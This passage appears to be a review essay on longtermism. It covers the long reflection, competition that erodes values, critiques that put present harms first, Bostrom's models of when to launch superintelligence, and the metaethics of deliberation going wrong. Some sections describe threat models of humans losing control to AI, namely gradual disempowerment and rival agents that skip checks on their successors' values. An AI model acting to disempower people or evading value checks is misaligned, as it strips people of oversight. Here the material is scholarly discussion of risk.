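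The earlier texts mostly support Ord. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, says in its research agenda that a long reflection might be warranted before "an irreversible decision of immense importance", such as whether to try to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Hanson himself quotes Ord's warning that a world run like one big country could permanently lock in bad values. In the same passage, Ord prefers the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

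But Hanson's argument about small choices does not depend on a total ban. In another passage that Hanson quotes, Ord lists genetic improvement of human biology among the bold actions that should wait. Such improvement could easily arrive in small steps. Clinics might screen embryos for one fatal disease, then for ten, then for a tendency to depression, then for height, and no single step would look radical enough to delay. If Ord allows these changes, humanity may alter itself irreversibly before it has finished thinking, but stopping them would require something much closer to Hanson's world government. Ord would probably allow many of them, since he values the untidy process that produces them. His plan would then protect people mainly from sudden mistakes and rely on them to notice gradual ones.

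Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), argues that humanity might need a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, to eliminate the risk of nuclear war. People would have to decide whether to create either before the reflection began, even though this is the kind of question they should settle during it. Stocker also doubts that humanity could hold off settling the galaxy for that long. If the first group to settle it gains a great deal, each group will be tempted to leave before the others, and waiting becomes less worthwhile as it seems more likely that somebody will leave. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this for some 500 generations.

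In a forum discussion of Hanson's post, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter agreed that the plan was rather dystopian but preferred even a permanent reflection to extinction, or to economic pressure remaking human minds. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that he would prefer an unregulated society of brain emulations (software copies of human minds, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*) to a reflection that never ends. So the two sides also disagree about what would be worth preserving, and better institutions would not settle that disagreement.

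Another commenter there thought the reflection might be too slow, because AI would probably decide humanity's future within a century or two. In his 2026 replies, Ord addresses this by including the most powerful AI among the things that must wait, since nobody has to run the risk of building it. But his plan then depends on the kind of long halt that Christiano thought too ambitious to count on.

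### Values that competition keeps shaping

Deliberation may never get free of competition. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined this possibility in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He imagines a "locust-like" rival that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. The strategy-stealing assumption works fairly well against a rival that wants resources for some further purpose, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Neither that rival nor Alice wants to waste a galaxy, so they could agree not to. The locust would burn the galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Alice's delegate can't copy this without destroying what she hoped to use, and it has no bargain to offer because the locust likes burning things.

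A less exotic rival might care less than Alice about whether its successors share its values. Alice's delegate has to check every new version of itself before handing over control, and the careless rival skips the checks. If the checks cut the delegate's growth from 10 per cent a year to 9, and the two start level, the rival will be about 10 per cent larger after ten years, two and a half times as large after a century, and nearly a hundred times as large after five centuries. The delegate can copy almost everything else the rival does, but skipping the checks would risk the values it is there to protect. Deliberation could survive a handicap of this size for Christiano's decade or generation, but not for Ord's thousands of years unless something also held the rival back.

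Carlsmith discusses possible controls, including bans on creating locust-like agents and enforced limits on military power, reproduction or settling space. He finds such control frightening because it could turn into tyranny or stagnation, but concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of it. Hanson's objection therefore applies again, since whoever enforced the limits might never give up the power to do so.

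In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland fed more people, so farming societies had enough people to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, other peoples moved away, died out or took up farming themselves, though no one had chosen this outcome for humanity.

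Assadi identifies three things that could prevent a repetition: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or weapons and geography that favour defence so heavily that each society can ignore its rivals. A strong enough defence would suit Alice and Bob best, because they would not have to agree on anything first. If each of the three has a 60 per cent chance of arising when the others have not, the chance that none arises is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. Assadi treats such a figure as a minimum, because a world government might still fail to control competition. He does not defend any particular number, but argues that only someone very confident of getting at least one of the three can dismiss the danger.

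Assadi also gives reasons for hope. Many countries today keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, and religions and constitutions have shaped societies for centuries without obviously being the most competitive. AI systems whose goals never changed might let a civilisation hold on to the values it chose. But he suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Wealth can't grow forever on limited resources, and if population growth caught up with it, people struggling to survive would have less to spare for anything else they valued.

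Continued competition might not destroy everything people care about. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values are themselves a product of evolution under Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short. If that is right, competition can produce values as well as erode them. But competition produced human values among creatures that raised children and lived in small groups, and AI systems that copy themselves in seconds might need very different habits to win. Carlsmith thinks consciousness could survive even in a locust's world, if any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious. He is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, because cooperation may benefit equals without giving the strong any reason to be kind.

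## The case for putting near-term harms first

Dai, Christiano and Ord disagree about how fragile deliberation is, but all three would ask people today to give something up for people who may live long after them. Critics of longtermism think that people who are suffering now should be helped first. Most of their reasons would still apply even if derailment were quite likely.

### The claims of people who already exist

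In *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya sets out the arithmetic that draws people to longtermism. If humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population, about 8 trillion people are yet to be born. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 8 million lives on average, more than the million people someone might save for certain today.

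The sum treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers reject this. They hold the intuition of neutrality, which says that making people happy is good, but creating extra happy people is neither good nor bad in itself. Setiya argues, as relayed in City Journal, that it is natural to think killing 99 per cent of the world's population would be almost as bad as killing everyone. MacAskill has to say that killing everyone would be far worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

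In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book, Plant (2023) gives a reason for treating present and future people differently. MacAskill compares distance in time to distance in space, but someone on the other side of the world exists whatever we do. Most people of the far future may never exist, and Plant doubts that we can benefit or harm people who never exist, any more than we can harm James Bond. Our choices also change who is born. Suppose Angela will exist if a government does nothing, and Bob will exist instead if it adopts some policy. The policy isn't better for Angela, who misses out on existing, and Plant thinks it isn't better for Bob either, since existing is never better for a person than not existing. So although the policy may produce a happier population, it doesn't improve anyone's life.

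Richard Chappell, another philosopher, replied to Setiya in *Puzzles for everyone*. He argues that if creating happy people has no value, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people who already exist could make up for the end of humanity. He suggests that readers tempted by the party imagine Cleopatra had made that choice. A commenter objected that people can be glad to be alive without thinking it important to create others like themselves.

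Chappell also describes a middle position. On this view, we have a reason to want what is good for Ann, who exists, and a separate reason to want a better world, which we could also bring about by creating a happy person, Ben. Ann comes first if the benefits are equal, but the benefits of creating enough people like Ben could outweigh the benefit to her. The view gives people alive now some priority without settling how much.

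Someone who holds the neutral view can still fear derailment, since people may have to live in a derailed future. Plant's point about Angela and Bob is harder to reconcile with that fear. Suppose a parliament passes a law this year that leads, by 2300, to a hereditary caste of slaves whose lives are barely worth living. Different people would have been born without the law, so on Plant's reasoning no slave could complain that it made her worse off, yet few people would conclude that the law was harmless.

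### Debts and rescues

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, objects to adding up welfare at all. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermists treat wellbeing as a quantity they can compare across any places and times. In Crary's view, this blinds them to injustices that nobody can recognise without knowing the history of the institutions that caused them.

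Suppose a factory owner dumps waste in a river and the villagers downstream fall ill. He calculates that the money needed to clean the river would save many more lives if he spent it on preventing a pandemic next century. Even if he is right, he owes that money to the villagers and can't treat it as charity to give wherever he chooses. Crary thinks that much of today's misery has unjust causes of this kind. She complains that effective altruism encourages very rich people to think of themselves as the greatest altruists in history without asking how they got rich.

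Duties of rescue raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who would ruin an expensive shirt to save a drowning child should also give money to save a starving child far away. Longtermists extend the argument from distance in space to distance in time. But the original case also suggests that this particular child has a claim on the person beside the water. That person would have a poor excuse for letting the child drown if he said he was on his way to slightly reduce some risk to a million unborn children.

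Longtermists can accept all of this and still ask what people should do with the rest of their money. Chappell notes that every serious moral theory gives some weight to doing good, including theories built around rights and duties. He cites John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, who thought a theory that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy". Setiya, despite his doubts, describes effective altruism as a bounded altruism that respects other people's rights. Such a longtermist would tell the factory owner to clean the river first, then give whatever money he had left to preventing pandemics.

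The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much money would be left for the far future. Setiya reports an estimate that people had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism by the time he wrote. If Crary is right about where great fortunes come from, some of that money may not be the donors' to give. The debts of the rich could even exceed their wealth, which would leave nothing for the far future until they had paid. Longtermists rarely discuss this possibility, and Crary doesn't estimate the size of the debts.

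Some critics doubt that people would keep respecting rights if they believed trillions of lives were at stake. After the fraud at FTX, an essay in Salon (2022) warned that longtermism could "justify" much worse acts, and distinguished MacAskill's moderate version from a radical one. The moderate version forbids such acts, but that might not stop a follower who had calculated that the benefits outweighed the harm.

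Crary's criticism also gives people who fear derailment a reason to worry about longtermism itself. If she is right that longtermism hides injustice from the people who use it, a civilisation that permanently adopted it would have made the kind of lasting mistake that Dai fears.

### Finding out what went wrong

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count malaria cases the following year. If the number hasn't fallen, its staff can check whether people are using the nets and try something else. Someone trying to improve how people reason in the year 3000 will never learn whether they succeeded. Dai's complaint that nobody can quickly test a philosophical answer also applies to his own plans.

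Plant makes a related argument from history. He couldn't find a convincing example in MacAskill's book of anyone who had deliberately changed the very long run. MacAskill gives most space to the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant supposes, generously, that they brought it forward by 300 years. That would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is 0.03 per cent of the million years in MacAskill's subtitle. Plant calls longtermism "altruism for megalomaniacs" and suspects wishful thinking. If nobody has succeeded before, he says, longtermists need to explain why they will.

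MacAskill concedes that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve our time would have had little idea what to do. He compares longtermists to explorers who don't know what they will meet but can still pack things that are useful almost anywhere. Longtermists can work to prevent wars and prepare for pandemics. Where the right course is unclear, as with advanced AI, they can develop a field of research so that people know more later. Plant replies that everyone already has reasons to do these things, so the "moral revolution" MacAskill promises may change very little in practice.

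The charity can learn from feedback whether its nets prevented malaria, but not whether malaria was the most important thing to work on. A slave trader in 1750 also had excellent feedback, because he could see from his accounts within a year whether a voyage had made money. This helped him pursue his goal more efficiently and gave him no reason to question it. If a whole society has mistaken goals, quick feedback on how well it is achieving them could make things worse.

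So a rule of working only where results come quickly would leave almost nobody working on derailment. Plant's argument better supports choosing long-run projects whose early effects people can check. For example, a group that wanted to preserve a society's ability to correct mistakes could measure how often and how quickly newspapers retract false stories. A rise in retractions this year wouldn't prove that anything will be better in the year 3000, but a fall would show that the project wasn't working.

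### Whose power the long view protects

People in the far future can't contradict those who claim to act on their behalf, and Crary thinks AI companies take advantage of this. She says longtermism presents building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most or all mental work) as humanity's most important philanthropic project, which lets the companies treat bias, exploited workers and environmental damage as minor problems. She quotes Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

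She also examines longtermism's funding. Musk gave $14 million to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $650 million in 2021. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, makes a similar point in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), reporting that MacAskill's book had a promotional budget of roughly $10 million.

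Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the AI research institute DAIR, wrote a paper with Torres on the movement to build AGI. They trace much of the thinking behind the movement to twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR's page on the paper is titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, after their acronym for a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the systems the movement produces harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people who build them use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for the damage. They would rather have researchers build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, than try to build one that does everything.

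A longtermist can reply that a belief may be true no matter who profits from it. Many longtermists also want the opposite of what the companies want. Dai asks for a pause of several decades, and Crary herself notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the movement to make AI safe, has called for a halt to AI research and for air strikes on data centres that violate it. She adds that during President Trump's second term the industry's mood has shifted from fear of AI towards accelerating its development. If the companies push ahead with or without longtermist arguments, those arguments may not be protecting them much.

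But a company can use part of an argument and ignore the rest. Its executives can tell legislators that the fate of humanity depends on AI, and then ask them to leave the work to the people who understand it. Money also affects which questions researchers study and which answers the public hears. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, doctors want someone else to repeat the trial, though they don't conclude that the drug is useless. Research on AI risk seems to call for the same caution when AI companies fund it.

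Crary proposes keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting university research in the humanities and social sciences. People who fear derailment have good reason to support both, because Christiano's plan is largely an attempt to stop money and power from determining what people come to believe.

### The people who die while others wait

Nick Bostrom, whom Crary credits with first formulating longtermism, recently made a very different argument for putting living people first. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them. If so, each day of delay means deaths that could have been prevented. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will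 certainly die without the operation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would let everyone stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years. If there is a chance x that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching now gives people more years on average whenever

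(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch only gave people 20 extra years, making 60 in total, it would fall to 33 per cent.

The threshold is not a level of risk that people ought to accept. At a risk of 90 per cent, the average is 140 years only because there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone gets 1,400 years and a nine-in-ten chance that everyone dies at once. Bostrom says that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and one of his later models allows for this caution.

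Those models also let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If p is the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If research reduces it by 1 per cent of its current level each year, the formula says to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths. If research reduces it by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is a little over nine years, and the remaining risk at launch is about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is just under four years and the remaining risk is about 3 per cent. Long delays are best when the risk is high and research makes progress at a moderate pace.

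Bostrom adds that caring less about distant years generally favours a later launch, though it can favour an earlier one if life afterwards would be much better. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. His most detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest just after a system exists, when people can study it directly, and they often favour pausing at that point for some months or a few years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before using it fully.

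The recommendation conflicts with Dai's plan for a long pause now. At today's rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year pause, and Bostrom would count every death that superintelligence could have prevented against the pause. Ord's period of reflection would ideally last thousands of years, so on these assumptions everyone now alive would miss the benefits.

But the models count only the interests of people who already exist, which leaves out most of what Dai and Ord care about. In 2003, Bostrom showed that even a very long delay could be best if the interests of all possible future people count and the delay reduces the risk to them. He says in a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that finding the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors. A commenter under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected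 people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim it is correct to count only existing people, but that doing so may be one part of a more plausible view. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, though he is 58 and older people have more to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's models.

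Derailment hardly affects these calculations either, because the catastrophe in them is human extinction. If a superintelligent adviser kept everyone healthy but permanently convinced them of a false morality, that would count as a success in the model. Even if Bostrom set the quality of life afterwards at half its present level, the threshold in his simplest model would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent.

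Yet long lives would also give people alive today a personal interest in avoiding derailment. If a woman of 30 could expect to live another 1,400 years, a tyranny or false belief system that took hold in 2100 might shape almost her whole life. She wouldn't need to care about future generations to want a safeguard against it. Bostrom's argument for hurrying therefore weakens the usual division between the interests of people alive today and those of people in the far future.

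The principle that the living come first settles little by itself, as the disagreement between Crary and Bostrom also shows. Crary wants people to stop treating the race to build AGI as a good cause, because she sees harm now and thinks the promised benefits rest on faith. Bostrom would move quickly because he thinks the benefits could be enormous.

### Harms that add up

Some researchers think people don't have to choose between present harms and lasting ones, because present harms could add up to a lasting one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, notes that Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms, none of which looks existential, build up until they cross a critical threshold. People usually class these smaller harms, such as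 those Crary lists, as AI ethics issues.

An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), makes the more modest claim that today's AI systems could make other existential risks worse, in addition to the harm they already do. For instance, a government that can't agree on basic facts may handle a nuclear crisis badly. The paper describes itself as a first step and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

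*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. As AI does more of the work that keeps economies and states running, people gradually lose influence over them. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even without a sudden advance in AI. A firm might replace its staff to cut costs, and a ministry might replace its clerks to save time. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but many such decisions could leave a government that no longer needs its people's work or taxes, and so has less reason to listen to them.

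*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. But the two trends could interfere with each other. A society that has lost its skilled staff and can't trust its own statistics may struggle to build power stations and computer chips. AI progress might then stall while people still had enough influence to regain what they had lost.

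### From one agency to a permanent mistake

Suppose a government replaces most of the scientists at its public-health agency with an AI system. The system misses a rise in lead in one city's water, and thousands of children drink it for two extra years. This is an ordinary near-term harm, and it would be serious even if it led to no further harm.

Meanwhile, the few remaining officials forget how to do the analysis themselves, so nobody at the agency can check its next figures on lead. Journalists and opposition politicians rely on the same figures, or on similar AI systems, so the public comes to believe that the water is safe. Crary says that generative AI already weakens public institutions, because people who hand over their tasks lose skills and stop making decisions together. Her example is the Department of Government Efficiency in the United States, which she says introduced systems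 that displaced expertise.

Many specialists take harms of this kind seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. About 22 per cent chose disinformation and influence, almost as many chose the loss of a shared sense of reality, and 23.5 per cent chose the centralisation of power. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. But the survey measured experts' worries about a five-year period, and it can't show that the agency's mistake would spread to the public.

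So far this is a setback. Parents may notice that their children are ill, voters can elect a government that hires the scientists back, and researchers abroad can test the water. For the failure to become a derailment, four more things have to happen. Voters have to leave the agency as it is. Other countries have to lose their independent checks as well. People everywhere have to lose the power to force a change, perhaps in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. And no later event, such as the arrival of a new generation or the collapse of the system, must be able to restore that power.

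All four steps are conjecture. If each had an even chance of happening after the previous ones, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent, which is very high for a permanent loss. If each had a one in ten chance, it would be one in 10,000. Nobody has evidence to show which figure is closer. The second step looks especially hard, because a single country that kept its own laboratories could show everyone else that they were wrong.

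The chain also supports only some near-term work, such as protecting independent statistics, the press and the courts. It's hard to make a similar case for treating malaria, so someone who wants to put malaria first still has to rely on the moral arguments for helping people who already exist.

### Do long-run fears distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* said people should stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. A committee of the British House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the warning and calls it unfair that mostly wealthy people in the global North decide that existential risks matter most.

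In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such fears change what ordinary people worry about. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned people were about different dangers.

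Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. The sample was large enough that the experiments would probably have detected a substantial fall in concern about present harms. If Hoes and Gilardi had divided it evenly among three or four groups and pooled the experiments, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would have been about a twentieth of the usual spread in people's answers.

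The result is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger leaves people with less worry for others. It is less informative about long exposure, because reading a few headlines differs from reading about doomsday every week for five years. The headlines were also about AI catastrophe in general, so the experiments didn't test how people would react to warnings about derailment. Some of those warnings might even increase concern about present harms, since both involve misleading news and weakened public institutions.

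Attitudes also can't show what happens to money and policy. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another, and a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings has to decide how to divide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against a simple theory of individual distraction, but leaves open whether existential fears affect which problems institutions put on their agendas, what they fund and what they regulate.

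*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the wider charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In one version of this charge, the talk makes AI seem more powerful and attracts investment, which then draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

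Another version of the distraction argument is that the prominence of technology executives draws attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that this could happen when executives resist regulation and argue for self-regulation. But it finds that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements restricted discussion of all kinds of harm. A company that wanted to use existential risk as a distraction would have no reason to discourage people from talking about it.

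Researchers would have to follow decisions over several years to settle the question about institutions. They could compare how much each foundation gave to work on bias, labour conditions and existential risk, and how many hours of parliamentary hearings each topic received, before and after public interest in AI surged in 2023. If spending on existential risk rose while spending on present harms fell, they would still have to check whether donors had moved money from one to the other or different donors had made separate decisions.

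## What would make the outcome of deliberation an error

Anyone who fears that deliberation will go off course assumes that it has a correct course. Suppose that in 2500, after centuries of free debate, everyone alive agrees to give up friendship, learning and art and to live from then on in steady bliss. Nobody forced them, and nobody ever objects or regrets it. Whether they have made a terrible mistake depends on what makes an outcome of deliberation an error.

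### Truth, ideal reflection and chosen procedure

One possible standard is moral truth. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. If realism is right, the people of 2500 may be wrong about value, as people once were about whether the sun circled the Earth. Neither unanimity nor another thousand years of debate would guarantee that they were right. But careful inquirers might eventually find the truth about value, as astronomers did about the sun.

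People who reject objective facts about value can still worry that deliberation will end in error. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. On this account, the choice of bliss is an error if the people who made it would have rejected it had they known more and reasoned better, and here too they could all be wrong together. Dai leaves both accounts open in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which describes a wrong destination as wrong "according to true normativity or actually competent reflection".

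We still have to specify what makes reflection ideal. People can differ over how much to trust a strong intuition against a simple theory, how to resolve contradictions in what they want, and how far reflection may take them from their present selves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a dilemma. If there is one correct standard for ideal reflection, its correctness is an objective fact much like those antirealists doubt. If people may each choose their own standard, two people's ideal selves can disagree without either being mistaken.

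Some antirealists accept this and recognise no standard beyond the process people choose. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* is sympathetic to a form of Humean constructivism, roughly the view that creatures who value things create values rather than discover them. He would count whatever values he ends up with as his true values if he reached them in a way he endorses. On this view, the people of 2500 made no error if they followed the procedure they chose.

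They could still go wrong in smaller ways. Someone might have drugged the water supply, ended the debate early against the agreed rules, or lied about how long the bliss would last. Derailment would then mean interference or factual mistakes, and the fear of these is still enough to justify much of Christiano's plan to protect deliberation. The constructivist also admits that society may not reflect as he would prefer or reach a result he would value. He could lose a great deal of what he cares about even if society as a whole had made no mistake.

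Another commenter in the same discussion suggests a cruder standard, which is to keep the future close to the values of 2026. He argues that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people today hate, some all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over. He acknowledges that past civilisations that did this would have preserved the obedience of wives to husbands. Under a standard fixed at present values, every later moral improvement counts as an error.

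### The factors of a large number

The commenter who proposed the 2026 standard also argued that a person's true values may differ from the result of the best reflection she can devise. He asked the constructivist to imagine having to find the prime factors of a number about 600 digits long. The constructivist soon finds 2 and 7. After a century of computing he has found no others, so he answers with 2, 7 and the enormous number left over. The questioner tells him this is wrong and suggests another divisor, which works, but his revised answer is still wrong. Finally, the questioner hypnotises him and leaves him certain that the factors are 2 and 2.

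A person can follow a sensible method honestly and still get a wrong answer. Someone who factors 120,862 by trying only the primes up to 80 will get 2 × 7 × 8,633 and take 8,633 for a prime, though it is 89 × 97. Her answer is wrong even before anyone corrects her. The commenter thinks reflection on values can miss something crucial in the same way. A good method of reflection would also have to distinguish helpful hints from manipulation such as hypnosis.

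The constructivist replied that a number has the same factors whatever procedure people use to look for them, so they can improve a procedure by making it better at finding them. If values are simply what a procedure produces, the procedure has nothing further to find. But he thought there was some truth in the analogy, because he didn't know which procedure he would endorse, and choosing one would partly be an attempt to discover what kind of person he was.

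His reply removes less of the worry than it seems to. On his view, being hypnotised into a conclusion is still an error, since he never agreed to be hypnotised. Missing information can also lead to error, if he would have wanted that information. He only has to give up the idea that he could still be wrong after following his chosen procedure perfectly and knowing everything he wanted to know. For realists, the analogy hides the difficulty Dai raised about testing philosophical answers. Anyone can check a divisor by dividing, but a civilisation might reject the truth about value because it is harder to test.

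A third participant doubted that people have true values that cover every situation, arguing that evolution gave them desires that work tolerably well in familiar surroundings. In strange ones, people have to extend those desires, and there may be several ways to do it. The commenter with the large number agreed that values could develop in several legitimate ways, but thought that others were illegitimate. He said reflection should reject slavery and keep people out of cults, though it may not matter exactly how libertarian they become. On this view, deliberation has a range of acceptable outcomes, and the harm from bad deliberation depends on how wide that range is.

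### Why the order of learning matters

Reflection is path-dependent if its result depends on the route as well as the starting point. The same commenter asks whether someone trying to solve ethics should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. What she learns first will affect how she sees everything she learns later, so slightly different versions of the same plan could lead her to sharply opposed conclusions.

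Suppose a reader scores her view of some moral question from −10 to 10, starting at 0. An argument moves her score by 4 points if it supports the side she already leans towards, or if she has no leaning yet, but by only 1 point if it opposes that side. If she reads two arguments in favour and then two against, her score goes to 4, 8, 7 and then 6. If she reads the same four arguments with the two against first, she finishes at −6, the opposite view.

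Some of this is bias. An ideal reasoner with a fixed body of evidence would reach the same conclusion in whatever order she read it. But the commenter doubts that even perfect memory and a vast intellect would ensure every idea a fair hearing regardless of when it came up, and he isn't sure what a fair hearing would be. Experience can also change what people care about. A man who spends ten years in a monastery and then studies economics may judge markets by their effect on the soul, while his twin, who did the same things in reverse order, may judge monasteries by what they produce, even if both understand the facts correctly.

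Present agreement may therefore be a poor guide to where reflection will end. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in directions one degree apart are only about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly two miles apart after 100 miles. People today have barely begun to reflect, and future technology may let them remake their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would give their reflection many more directions to take.

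Path dependence, where the order of learning affects the conclusion, is a direct threat for realists, because at most one of two incompatible conclusions can be true. People who believe in ideal reflection have to accept that they may have many ideal selves who disagree. Constructivists can say that they get to choose the order of learning too, but they will already have learned a good deal, in an order they didn't choose, before they make that choice.

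Even one person's values at one moment may not form a single scale. Another commenter gave the example of video games, which players may want for the graphics, enjoy for the play itself and approve of afterwards for the story. He asked whether more reflection could reveal whether wanting, enjoying or approving should count most. Dai thought it quite plausible that people could eventually answer this through philosophy, though they might not know until they had done much more of it. He wanted to find out before anyone made an irreversible choice, and this case for caution doesn't depend on knowing which standard is right.

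### How small the target may be

Even a real error could matter little if most of the futures people might reach are nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that this is unlikely. They give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1, defining the latter as a future so good that only about one possible future in 10,000 would be at least as good. A future scores below 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

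"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Even this future, which most people would call a triumph, could contain a single moral mistake that loses most of the value that was possible, and its inhabitants might never notice.

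One such mistake would be to adopt a false theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains good experiences. Others think that friendship, knowledge and beauty also matter for their own sake. Today the choice between these theories makes little practical difference, because health, money and education help with nearly everything. A civilisation that can design new kinds of minds would have to choose between them, and no choice is safe on both views. If it fills the world with blissful beings who know and love nothing, as the people of 2500 did, and the broader theory is right, it has lost almost everything of value. Filling the world with rich, striving lives would be an enormous waste if the hedonists are right, because the same resources could have produced far more happiness.

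Impatience could do as much harm. Suppose a society in 2100 values each year 2 per cent less than the year before. It would accept one extra unit of value next year even if it meant losing half a unit every year from 2300 for a million years, because the discounted losses add up to less than half a unit. If the discount is a mistake, the society has given up half a million units of value to gain one.

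To show how single flaws can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. The factors might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Small shortfalls also add up. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, points out that ten factors at 0.9 each give a product of just 0.35. If there are N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then

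expected value = (1/2)^N

With five factors this is about 0.03, while a future lucky enough to rank in the top tenth of one per cent scores 0.48.

The model has serious weaknesses. One critic of the essays objects that none of its factors can be negative, though a civilisation that spread suffering animals or mistreated digital minds across many star systems might be worse than no civilisation. The critic also notes that hundreds of factors would make the expected value absurdly small. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and splitting one into two cuts the expected value in half.

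The assumption of independence matters even more for deliberation. A society that reasons well about happiness would probably reason well about freedom too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be one sixth, more than five times the figure for independent factors. The model makes the future look fragile, but it also gives people a strong reason to improve how they deliberate, because better deliberation could improve every factor at once.

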